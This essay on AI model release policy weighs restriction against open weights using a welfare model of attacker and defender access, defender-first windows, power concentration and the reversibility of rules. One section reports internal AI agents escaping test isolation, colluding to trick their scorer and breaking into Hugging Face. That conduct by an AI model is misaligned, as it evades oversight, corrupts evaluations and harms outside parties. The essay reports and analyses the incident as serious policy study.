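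So defenders had about a week after the patches before the first success in that log, though a skilled attacker may have broken in somewhere unnoticed. Some expect defenders to have much less time in future. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the researcher Himanshu Anand, who says that AI can turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes and that "the 90 day disclosure policy is dead". The policy gives software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder makes it public. PHP's flaws were harder to exploit than Anand's figure suggests. But Anand also says that unrelated researchers now find the same flaw within weeks of each other, and three teams did so here within a fortnight, so an attacker with the same models could have found it too.

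The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. In November the developers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that an October patch had only partly fixed, as Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

The case is good evidence that defenders gain from access to strong models, but it supports wide hosted access more than open weights, because the finders didn't need to download the weights. OpenAI's report on the same day suggests that PHP might have received a warning even if the company had kept GPT-5.6 Sol to itself. Outside access probably matters more for the many programs that OpenAI's staff will never examine.

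Calif found the attack in 12 days, but repairing the flaw took 71. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. Since July, that group had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Giving more people a model that finds flaws adds to this load unless somebody also pays for repairs. OpenAI concedes that vulnerability reports alone protect nobody. PHP's users were better off during those 71 days if attackers had no comparable model, which is an argument for restriction. Whether restriction keeps such a model from attackers depends on who can find a substitute first.

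### Who finds a substitute first

Commey's welfare model of July 2026, since revised, expresses this race as a calculation. In it, a developer withholds a finished AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. Meanwhile, two groups look for a substitute: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and dispersed defenders, such as the maintainers of small software projects.

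Attackers and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute. If attackers find one at a rate of *a* per year, they wait 1/*a* years on average. Every route adds to the rate, including theft, distillation, resold access, a rival's release and the group's own development. A substitute counts only if it is good enough for the task, so a model that finds flaws may not count for someone who needs to repair them. In Commey's baseline, the attackers' rate is 0.95 and their average wait is 1.05 years, while the defenders' rate, *d*, is 0.70 and their average wait is 1.43 years.

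Withholding the model then gives attackers an advantage, in discounted years of access, of

(1/ρ) × [*a*/(*a* + ρ) − *d*/(*d* + ρ)]

where ρ is the discount rate. The fraction *a*/(*a* + ρ) is the share of the discounted future in which attackers have a substitute. It rises with *a*, so the whole expression is positive exactly when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the two fractions are 0.73 and 0.67, and the advantage is 0.18 years, or about two months. Without discounting it would be 0.38 years, which is just the difference between the average waits. These are averages, and at the baseline rates the defenders would still get their substitute first about 42% of the time.

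Commey also asks whose access a release would increase most by a given date. A release adds little for a group that would probably have had a substitute by then. The table applies the baseline rates to a date one year ahead.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
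| Unskilled attackers | Close to 0% | Almost 100 points |

Release adds more for defenders than for sophisticated attackers here, but other rates can reverse this. If attackers had a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, release would add 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders. The model might also be much more useful for attack. If it were five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, attackers would gain slightly more from release even with rates of 2 for attackers and 0.5 for defenders.

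### When broad release wins

Even if restricting a model gives attackers an advantage, releasing it isn't necessarily the right choice, because release has other effects. It gives sophisticated attackers the model immediately, sooner than they would have found a substitute. It also helps defenders and ordinary users, lets unskilled attackers misuse the model, and may cause a permanent loss.

Commey works out a threshold for a simplified case in which harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability. Let θ be the net loss from release if sophisticated attackers had no hope of a substitute, as a fraction of the harm that permanent access would let them do. Broad release is better than controlled access if the attackers' rate exceeds

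ρθ/(1 − θ)

At that rate, attackers would have a substitute for a fraction θ of the discounted future even if the developer withheld the model. The other effects of release must make up for the remaining fraction, 1 − θ, of the harm attackers cause. The next table uses the discount rate of 0.35.

| Net value of release's other effects, as a share of attackers' potential harm | Threshold rate | Release wins if attackers' average wait is under |
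|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 2.9 years |
| 20% | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| 10% | 3.15 | 3.8 months |
| Zero or negative | None | Controlled access always wins |

If the other effects of release do enough good to outweigh the full potential harm, release is better however long an attacker would take to find a substitute. A fast attacker is therefore a reason to publish only if publication does enough good elsewhere. When the other effects are harmful on balance, because misuse by unskilled people or the permanent loss is large, even an attacker who would find a substitute within a day is no reason to release.

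In the extreme case, a state already has an equivalent model, so withholding another doesn't weaken it but may leave defenders worse equipped. Release is then better if the yearly gains to defenders and the public, minus the yearly harm from added misuse, exceed ρ times the extra permanent loss. With Commey's baseline of 0.38 for that loss, the yearly net gain would have to exceed 0.13 in the same units.

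### How long a defender-first window needs to be

A defender-first window is meant to put defenders ahead of attackers by giving selected defenders early access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders and argued that their time to prepare was running out. OpenAI sells that access, so it gains from such a policy whether or not defenders actually get ahead.

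In Commey's model the window works only if a defender has finished putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(μ + *a*)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the attacker if time were unlimited. The second factor is the chance that either of them finishes before the window closes.

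| Defenders' deployment rate | Attackers' rate | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | One year | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4 | Unlimited | 11% |
| 2.5 | 4 | One year | 38% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | One year | 70% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | Three months | 42% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | Two weeks | 9% |

The top row is Commey's example of a window that looks long but achieves little. Defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so extending the window hardly helps. Raising the defenders' rate from 0.5 to 2.5 a year more than triples the chance. The last three rows use Commey's baseline rates, at which a one-year window gives most of the possible benefit, but a two-week hold, such as Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, would seldom give a defender time to finish.

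PHP's patches came out 83 days after the audit began, which is a rough guide to the time defenders need. Open models have recently matched closed ones after a lag of four to seven months. If that lag held, and defenders started work on the day a closed model appeared and also took 83 days, users would have between one and four months to install the patches before a comparable open model came out.

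These chances are probably too high for a real ecosystem. Commey's formula covers one representative defender and leaves out leaks, patches that don't work, and organisations that install patches late or never. All of these occurred with PHP. Commey therefore recommends tying a window to milestones, such as tested patches and the share of important software they cover, so that the public release doesn't depend on the calendar alone.

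### How the four policies rank

Commey then compares four policies using the full model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Each policy's score is

∫ e^(−ρ*t*) × (*b* − *H*) d*t* − *I*

where *b* is the yearly benefit, *H* is the yearly harm and *I* is the one-time irreversible loss. To see how far the ranking depends on the inputs, Commey repeated the comparison with 2,048 combinations of thirteen of them, and again with wider ranges. The final column of the table shows how often each policy came first with the wider ranges. Its figure for the defender-first window is what remains after subtracting the other three.

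| Policy | Baseline score | Share of 2,048 settings won | With wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Safeguarded open weights at once | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Only the differences between the scores matter. "Safeguarded" means the developer publishes the model with protections that a skilled user can remove but a casual one may not. The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed. Commey warns against reading this result as a recommendation.

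The shares count how many combinations each policy won and are not probabilities. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the competing effects and did not estimate them from data. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7% of combinations, and with wider ones it almost ties for first place. Many of the window's wins are also narrow, and in 118 of 642 it beat the next policy by less than 0.01.

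The window's lead at the baseline depends heavily on discounting. At a discount rate of 0.35, anything a year away counts about 30% less, so postponing the irreversible loss of 0.38 by 1.72 years reduces it by 0.17. The window leads immediate safeguarded release by only 0.045, so without that reduction a window of this length would fall behind. Someone who thinks a catastrophe in 2028 is nearly as bad as one in 2026 has reason to give the reduction little weight. Commey varied thirteen inputs but kept the discount rate fixed.

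Real releases also differ from the baseline in how quickly people can use what they download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, which a state agency can buy and a small hospital usually can't. Commey tested such delays separately and found that immediate safeguarded release beat the window only if defenders put the published model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did. Publication therefore doesn't automatically help dispersed defenders, though many people argue for it on their behalf. These defenders may need a smaller version of the model, or a company to host it for them.

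Nobody has yet measured the most important inputs. The lag of open models behind closed ones is the time between two releases, not the time a particular attacker or defender needs to get an adequate tool. Commey lists other gaps, including how often hosted services block legitimate defensive work and how much harm comes from people who could not cause it without a public release.

### Unskilled attackers and slow defences

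Supporters of restriction can accept Commey's result about sophisticated attackers and still prefer to withhold the model, because unskilled attackers have the fewest alternatives to it. They can't steal weights or train a rival model, so a public release gives them nearly all of the model's capability at once. The attempts on PHP suggest that there are many such attackers. Security companies traced many of the attempts to botnets, networks of hijacked machines that attack large numbers of targets automatically. Of the attempts GreyNoise recorded, two succeeded, both from the same address. A better tool could raise that number even if the attackers became no more skilled.

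Commey represents these attackers by a yearly cost of misuse, set at 0.62 for minimally restricted weights. Controlled access reduces this cost by 96%, and removable safeguards by 62%. The misuse cost affects the choice more than the speed of sophisticated attackers does. Controlled access was the best option in 2.5% of settings when the misuse cost was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Across the range of attacker speeds, its share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9%.

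The baseline lead of safeguarded open weights over controlled access is therefore easy to reverse. It disappears if the misuse cost rises from 0.62 to about 0.98, or if safeguards deter about 42% of casual misuse instead of 62%. The 62% may be optimistic over time, because one skilled person can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered copy for casual users who may not know how to do it themselves.

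The one-time loss *I* covers only the harm from being unable to recall the copies. Ordinary misuse counts under *H*, so a supporter of restriction who enters the same expected attacks in both counts them twice. With everything else at the baseline, controlled access overtakes immediate safeguarded release if *I* rises from 0.38 to about 0.73. Controlled access overtakes the defender-first window only if *I* roughly triples, because the window postpones that loss.

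Biology is the strongest counterexample to the claim that broad access helps defenders. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei worries that capable models may let people use widely available materials to quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons. Even in the best case, he argues, defence would take years, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Models can speed up vaccine design much more easily than testing, manufacture and distribution.

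Several parts of Commey's model can represent this difference, including the harm that attackers do with a given amount of capability. Suppose the other effects of release are worth 20% of attackers' potential harm. Release is then the better choice if attackers would otherwise wait less than 8.6 months for a substitute. If the potential harm doubles and nothing else changes, those effects are worth only 10% of it, and the wait would have to be less than 3.8 months.

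The speed of defence also matters. If defenders need three years on average and attackers find a substitute in about one, a two-year window works only 24% of the time, and even an unlimited one only 26%. When attackers can find a substitute that quickly, restriction by one developer offers little protection, however slow the defence. If attackers would need ten years, the two-year window works 45% of the time and the unlimited one 77%. The biology case for restriction is therefore much stronger if every developer with a comparable model also withholds it.

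It is also uncertain how much today's models would help an unskilled attacker in biology, because Hong and colleagues' trial covered only models of mid-2025. If a laboratory found that a newer model greatly helped novices, it would have reason to raise both the misuse cost and the attackers' potential harm in Commey's model, and either change favours controlled access.

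## Offensive capability in the hands of those allowed access

In Commey's model, attackers and defenders both start without the withheld AI model and have to find a substitute. But the developer, its approved partners and any government that can give them orders already have the withheld model. The second reply to the irreversibility argument concerns what these insiders could do while everyone else waits.

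1. A restriction does not remove a capability. It leaves it with the developer, the partners it approves and the governments with power over them.
2. If the capability is strong enough, those who hold it gain an advantage over everyone else.
3. They can use the advantage to entrench themselves, making their position so secure that nobody can later remove them or catch up.
4. Entrenchment may be as hard to reverse as the publication of weights.

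Conclusion: someone who restricts a model may be closing off options rather than keeping them open.

The first step is hard to deny, because unless a developer deletes a model, someone still has access to it. The other steps depend on how large the insiders' advantage is, how long it lasts, and who can check how they use it.

### How access to Mythos widened

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source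 ones. It offered up to $100 million in free usage.

These partners got a tool that their competitors could not buy. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI similarly vetted security researchers and gave them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to hunt for bugs and study malware.

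Anthropic had refused to let the military use its software unconditionally, and the Pentagon had barred the company from contracts. Other US officials negotiated for access to Mythos anyway. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes one of them complaining that Anthropic was using the model "to find friendly ears in the government". The official was hostile to Anthropic, but the complaint describes a real way for a developer to turn a withheld capability into political influence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, was already using the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

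The White House objected when Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) puts the intended total at 120. Officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity, but the company replied, "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

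A larger expansion went ahead on 2 June, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the newcomers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes, so outsiders could not check how well the choices fitted that standard. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those admitted.

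Ten days later the government overrode this arrangement for the newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a workaround. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. A set of American organisations approved by the government regained access to Mythos 5 first.

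Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that in August the company built the model into a security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
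|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants must prove their identity, and most must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Members of Project Glasswing move to that tier automatically.

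The restriction has therefore loosened. About 50 organisations had access in April and about 200 in June, and by October an independent researcher with a passport and a paid account could apply. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text by which companies bill) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current version at $8 and $40, a cut of 68%. It also describes Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic now sells that model to anyone and restricts only its use for work that the safeguards would otherwise block.

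Even so, Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 it had admitted by then were at most about one in a thousand of these. Some outsiders also gained access without permission. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of them had been using Mythos Preview since its release, though apparently not for attacks. Such unauthorised access weakens the protection that restriction offers, while law-abiding outsiders still go without the model.

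### From a head start to entrenchment

A few months' lead in finding software flaws does not amount to lasting power. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored close to Mythos Preview on the benchmark of browser flaws. (The comparison is rough because CAISI and Z.ai ran the benchmark separately.) Anthropic's partners had moved on to Mythos 5 by then, so they still had a lead, but they could keep it only as long as Anthropic stayed ahead.

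Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that future systems could turn a lead into permanent control. They are writing about AI that is more capable than people across the board. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove that obstacle:

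- Political or military leaders could replace their human staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- Senior people at a developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then deploy, including in the armed forces.
- A small group could get exclusive use of superhuman skills in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and build up its power until it could stage a coup.

Restricting release most directly affects exclusive use, because it limits who has the skills. It may also make hidden loyalties harder to discover, since fewer outsiders can examine the model. It matters least for replacing human staff, because a president could fill the army with loyal machines whether or not the public could download the same model. A regime that no longer depends on human soldiers and officials has little to fear from mutinies or strikes, so the usual means of removing it would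 be gone.

Their remedies include rules against misuse inside AI companies, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the strongest systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. None of these measures requires a developer to publish its model's weights.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a more extreme form of concentration, proposed in some governance plans, in which a single Western project would build AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad" because of the power it would concentrate. Without rival projects, fewer people would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project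 would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would probably become closely tied to the US government, which would leave one centre of power where there had been several.

Forethought grants that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies. The project might have better security, although it would attract more determined thieves. It could ease or worsen a race with China, since a larger American lead would leave more time for caution but might prompt China to centralise too.

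A single centralised AI project could promise to let other companies sell its models, or to limit its own political activity, but Forethought thinks such promises would be "easier to go back on" than competition, because a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive. This is the closest it comes to claiming that centralising is harder to undo than leaving development divided. Forethought also asks what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

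One can build an irreversibility argument against centralisation from these points. Separate projects can merge later, but a merged project may become strong enough to resist division. Under premise 4, a government that is unsure should therefore keep the projects separate. But this asymmetry is uncertain, since courts have broken up powerful monopolies. Keeping several projects can also have irreversible results, for example if a thief steals the weights from the least secure one.

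Withholding weights is much milder than merging every developer. If five companies each keep their best model on their own servers, they still have reasons to compete and to report one another's failures. Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unconditional use also shows that a private holder can resist its government, which a project merged with the government could hardly do. The risk of entrenchment therefore depends more on the number of independent holders than on whether any of them publishes its weights.

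### A restricted model that did harm outside

Insiders can also cause harm without wanting power. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents in its hacking tests were supposed to stay isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. They got around both limits and then broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own.

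Two employees of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research then investigated the agents' actions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat on the test and about 700 joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI did release, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Agents most often took part to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

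The attack shows that a model can endanger the public even when the public has no access to it. It is not evidence that developers will use restricted models to gain power, because nobody at OpenAI ordered it. OpenAI was also slow to notice. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. An alert led OpenAI to start an investigation on 19 July, and it connected the two events a day later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate. One internal team had seen some of the forbidden communication in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant.

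Supporters of restriction can cite the same incident. Although restriction did not prevent the harm, it let OpenAI prevent a repetition by locking away the model's weights once it understood what had happened. This would have achieved little if OpenAI had already published the weights. The advantage may be temporary, because OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

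### Holding insiders to account

The best answer to the second reply is that an identifiable holder can face an audit or a lawsuit. The three investigators, who took no payment, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 records of what agents had done, including their written reasoning. Nobody could arrange such an inquiry into an anonymous person who had downloaded a model and run it at home. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

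But OpenAI agreed to the inquiry voluntarily and had a say in its limits. Nearly all the data covered 7 to 13 July, although the agents' forbidden communication had begun in May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards had worked and how far the security breach had gone. Voluntary audits are a weak check because a company with something to hide can decline them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst.

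Governments are harder to hold to account than companies. A court can order a company to pay damages, but an intelligence agency can classify the evidence, and a leader who has seized power can ignore the court. In the top tier of Anthropic's programme, the government helps decide who gets the model and may also use such models itself. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually run large security projects of this kind. Such a body would help only if it could examine the government's use as well as the partners'.

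Accountability is a good reason to prefer a few known holders when the worry is carelessness or ordinary crime. It protects much less against entrenchment, because people are entrenched, by definition, when others can no longer hold them to account.

### Whether wide release would prevent entrenchment

The events of 2026 support a modest version of the claim that restricting access does harm by concentrating power. Partners gained a commercial advantage, outsiders had to lobby for access, and one government order could switch off two models for everybody. Critics of restriction often conflate this claim with another, that wide release would prevent the concentration. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because power may also become concentrated under wide release.

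Dario Amodei's primary concern in Anthropic's July statement is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He ranks misuse second. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its army and security services. This is also a fear of entrenchment, but publishing other models would not take the secret one away. It would give potential victims something to defend themselves with, which would be more useful if the published model were nearly as good as the secret one, though the state could download it too.

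Powerful organisations can also get more out of the same download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for each installation of Kimi K3, so an agency with 64,000 could run a thousand installations, while an opposition party might struggle to rent enough for one. Having more installations helps because agents can divide up work. OpenAI found that the agents in the July attack could do far more together than any one of them could have done alone.

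Supporters of release can fairly respond that the most powerful organisations usually have a comparable model already, so publication adds little to what they can do, while people who had nothing get their first copy. This supports release only if the first copy helps the weak more than extra copies help the strong. That seems plausible for a newspaper checking its own servers for flaws, because it needs to find each flaw only once. It is less plausible for surveillance or propaganda, where an organisation with a thousand times the computing power can watch or write to far more people.

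Publication does have a clear advantage over even the most generous hosted access, because no government can withdraw the weights. The June 2026 order, an example of the single point of failure that the July letter warned about, would not have stopped a foreign hospital from using a model it had already downloaded. Outsiders can also search published weights for hidden loyalties. However, the model that would give insiders an advantage is the developer's next one, which may still be private.

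The two-period example from earlier makes it possible to see how much depends on the second claim. There, waiting for test results was worth 8 and publishing at once was worth 4. Suppose that if the developer waits, there is a chance *e* that insiders entrench themselves before the results come in. They then never publish, and their rule costs society a further 100. Publishing at once removes a share *k* of that chance. Waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 100*e*, and publishing is worth 4 − 100*e*(1 − *k*). The two are equal when

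*e* = 4/(8 + 100*k*)

| Effect of publication on the chance of entrenchment | Publishing is better if that chance exceeds |
|---|---|
| Removes it entirely | 3.7% |
| Halves it | 6.9% |
| Lowers it by a tenth | 22% |
| No effect | 50% |
| Raises it by a twentieth | Never |

If publication reliably prevents entrenchment, even a small chance of entrenchment defeats the case for waiting. If publication has no effect, the threshold is 50%, the same as the earlier result for a restriction that nobody lifts, and the size of the loss makes no difference. Raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 lowers the first figure in the table to 0.4% but doesn't change the fourth. A critic therefore can't win the argument just by describing how terrible a permanent dictatorship would be.

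The chance in the first column is also likely to be small if developers withhold one model for a few months, but it could grow if they withhold one model after another. Ten such delays with a 1% chance each add up to a chance of nearly 10%, much as a series of releases with small marginal risks can add up to a large risk.

Developers and governments can also reduce concentration without publishing the strongest weights. Forethought suggests making a leading project sell cheap access to models close to its best. The project could also have to sell rival projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. These sales would keep competitors from falling too far behind, and more people could notice abuse. But thieves could steal the weights from any of the buyers, and cheap hosted access would not protect customers if a government ordered the provider to cut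 them off.

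## Whether restrictions and their enforcement can be undone

According to premise 2, people can relax a restriction later with tolerable losses. Those losses include opportunities missed while they wait, such as the chance to repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. The third reply to the irreversibility argument is that officials may keep a restriction after the reasons for it have gone, and even if they lift it, they may keep the powers they acquired to enforce it.

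A developer that is withholding a model can release it without anyone's permission, as Z.ai did when it published GLM-5.3 after two weeks. A rule that binds other people lasts until an official, a court or a legislature ends it, and each may have reasons to keep it.

### What can hold a rule in place

A ban on publishing strong models would remove the cheapest competitors of companies that sell hosted access, so those companies would have good reason to defend it. Many more people might gain from repeal, but most would gain only a little, and few would know what they were missing.

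In AI, some large companies oppose restrictions. The federal government's review of new models excludes open-weight models, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes this partly to a campaign led by the chip maker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. A ban on open-weight models would therefore have rich opponents at first, but it might have fewer after several years, once companies that depended on the models had closed or changed their business.

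Officials are under a different pressure, because victims can blame them for an attack that used a model they allowed, while nobody can name the patients who would have been helped by a harmless model they held back. In the earlier example, a benign model was worth 10 a period and a dangerous one did 30 in harm, so society gains from lifting a restriction when the chance of danger is below 25%. An official who counts all of the harm but only a fraction *f* of the benefit will lift it only when that chance is below 10*f*/(10*f* + 30).

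| Share of the benefit the official counts | Lifts the restriction if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| All of it | 25% |
| Half | 14% |
| A fifth | 6% |
| A twentieth | 2% |

Suppose tests put the chance of danger at 10%. Lifting the restriction would then be worth 6 a period on average, but an official who counted only a fifth of the benefit would keep the restriction. This bias should be weaker when people have already used the model, because they notice and complain when they lose access.

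A ban can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify repealing it. In 1973 the US government banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so it would have applied even to a silent aircraft. Manufacturers had little reason to develop a quiet supersonic aircraft when it couldn't fly that fast on domestic routes. No president ordered the rule's repeal until June 2025. A ban on an AI model would similarly stop people from learning how schools or criminals respond to it, although laboratory tests and hosted access could still supply other evidence.

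The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known general account of why emergency powers last in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that wars and depressions wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of American government. Like a ratchet, government expanded in each crisis and then shrank only part of the way back. *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of the book, stresses that Higgs was concerned with coercive power, which can grow without showing up in a budget.

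Econlib (2014) quotes an objection to this account from the economist Tyler Cowen, who says that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. He adds that many Western governments were already growing before 1914. *Crises and government* (2018) is more favourable to Higgs, since it found that governments tended to be larger five years after a currency crisis and larger still after ten. Durevall and Henrekson (2011) tested the ratchet on Swedish and British data going back to the early 19th century in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*. As their title suggests, they expect little of any single theory.

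Most of this evidence concerns spending, which is a poor guide to whether officials will repeal a particular rule. A government can grow while dropping many restrictions. The United States ended nearly all its wartime rationing within two years of the end of the Second World War, in the middle of the period Higgs describes.

### Restrictions that ended quickly and restrictions that lingered

Individual cases bear more directly on whether restrictions can be undone. The table compares five restrictions that governments or scientists lifted, some within weeks, with three that long outlasted the reasons given for them or were broader than those reasons required.

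| Restriction | Began | Ended | Main reason for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 | The scientists who called for it agreed on safety measures to replace it |
| US export controls on strong encryption | Cold War | Mostly in January 2000 | Foreign competitors, freely available software, lawsuits, industry pressure |
| US pause on funding some virus research | October 2014 | December 2017 | The government had a new review procedure ready |
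| US AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | A new administration opposed it |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Anthropic added a filter, and the government accepted it |
| US entry ban on people with HIV | 1987 | January 2010 | Congress made it law after health officials had proposed dropping it |
| US munitions controls on communications satellites | 1999 | 2014 | Congress had taken away the president's power to lift them |
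| US ban on supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Repeal ordered in June 2025 | The rule limited speed and discouraged work on quieter aircraft |

The pause on recombinant DNA is the most encouraging precedent for a temporary restriction. Biologists feared that joining genes from different species might create dangerous bacteria, and in July 1974 some of them publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Seven months later, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976. Laboratories then worked under containment without the feared outbreaks, so the agency repeatedly loosened the rules. Universities still have the committees that the guidelines created.

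Encryption controls ended largely because they had stopped working. The US government had classed strong encryption software with weapons, but by the 1990s people could download it and foreign companies could sell it. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues that when controls are too strict, buyers turn to other suppliers and other countries develop their own technology. His examples include encryption, night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. A restriction that ends this way is only partly reversible, because American firms have already lost customers to foreign competitors.

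The virus-research pause, which lasted a little over three years, covered federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this type, so a restriction that has been lifted can be reimposed. Reimposing one is less useful for model weights, because people may already have copies by then.

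The Diffusion Rule had hardly any time to gain supporters. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes, the Biden administration published the rule on 13 January 2025. It placed controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, but excluded published weights. The Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

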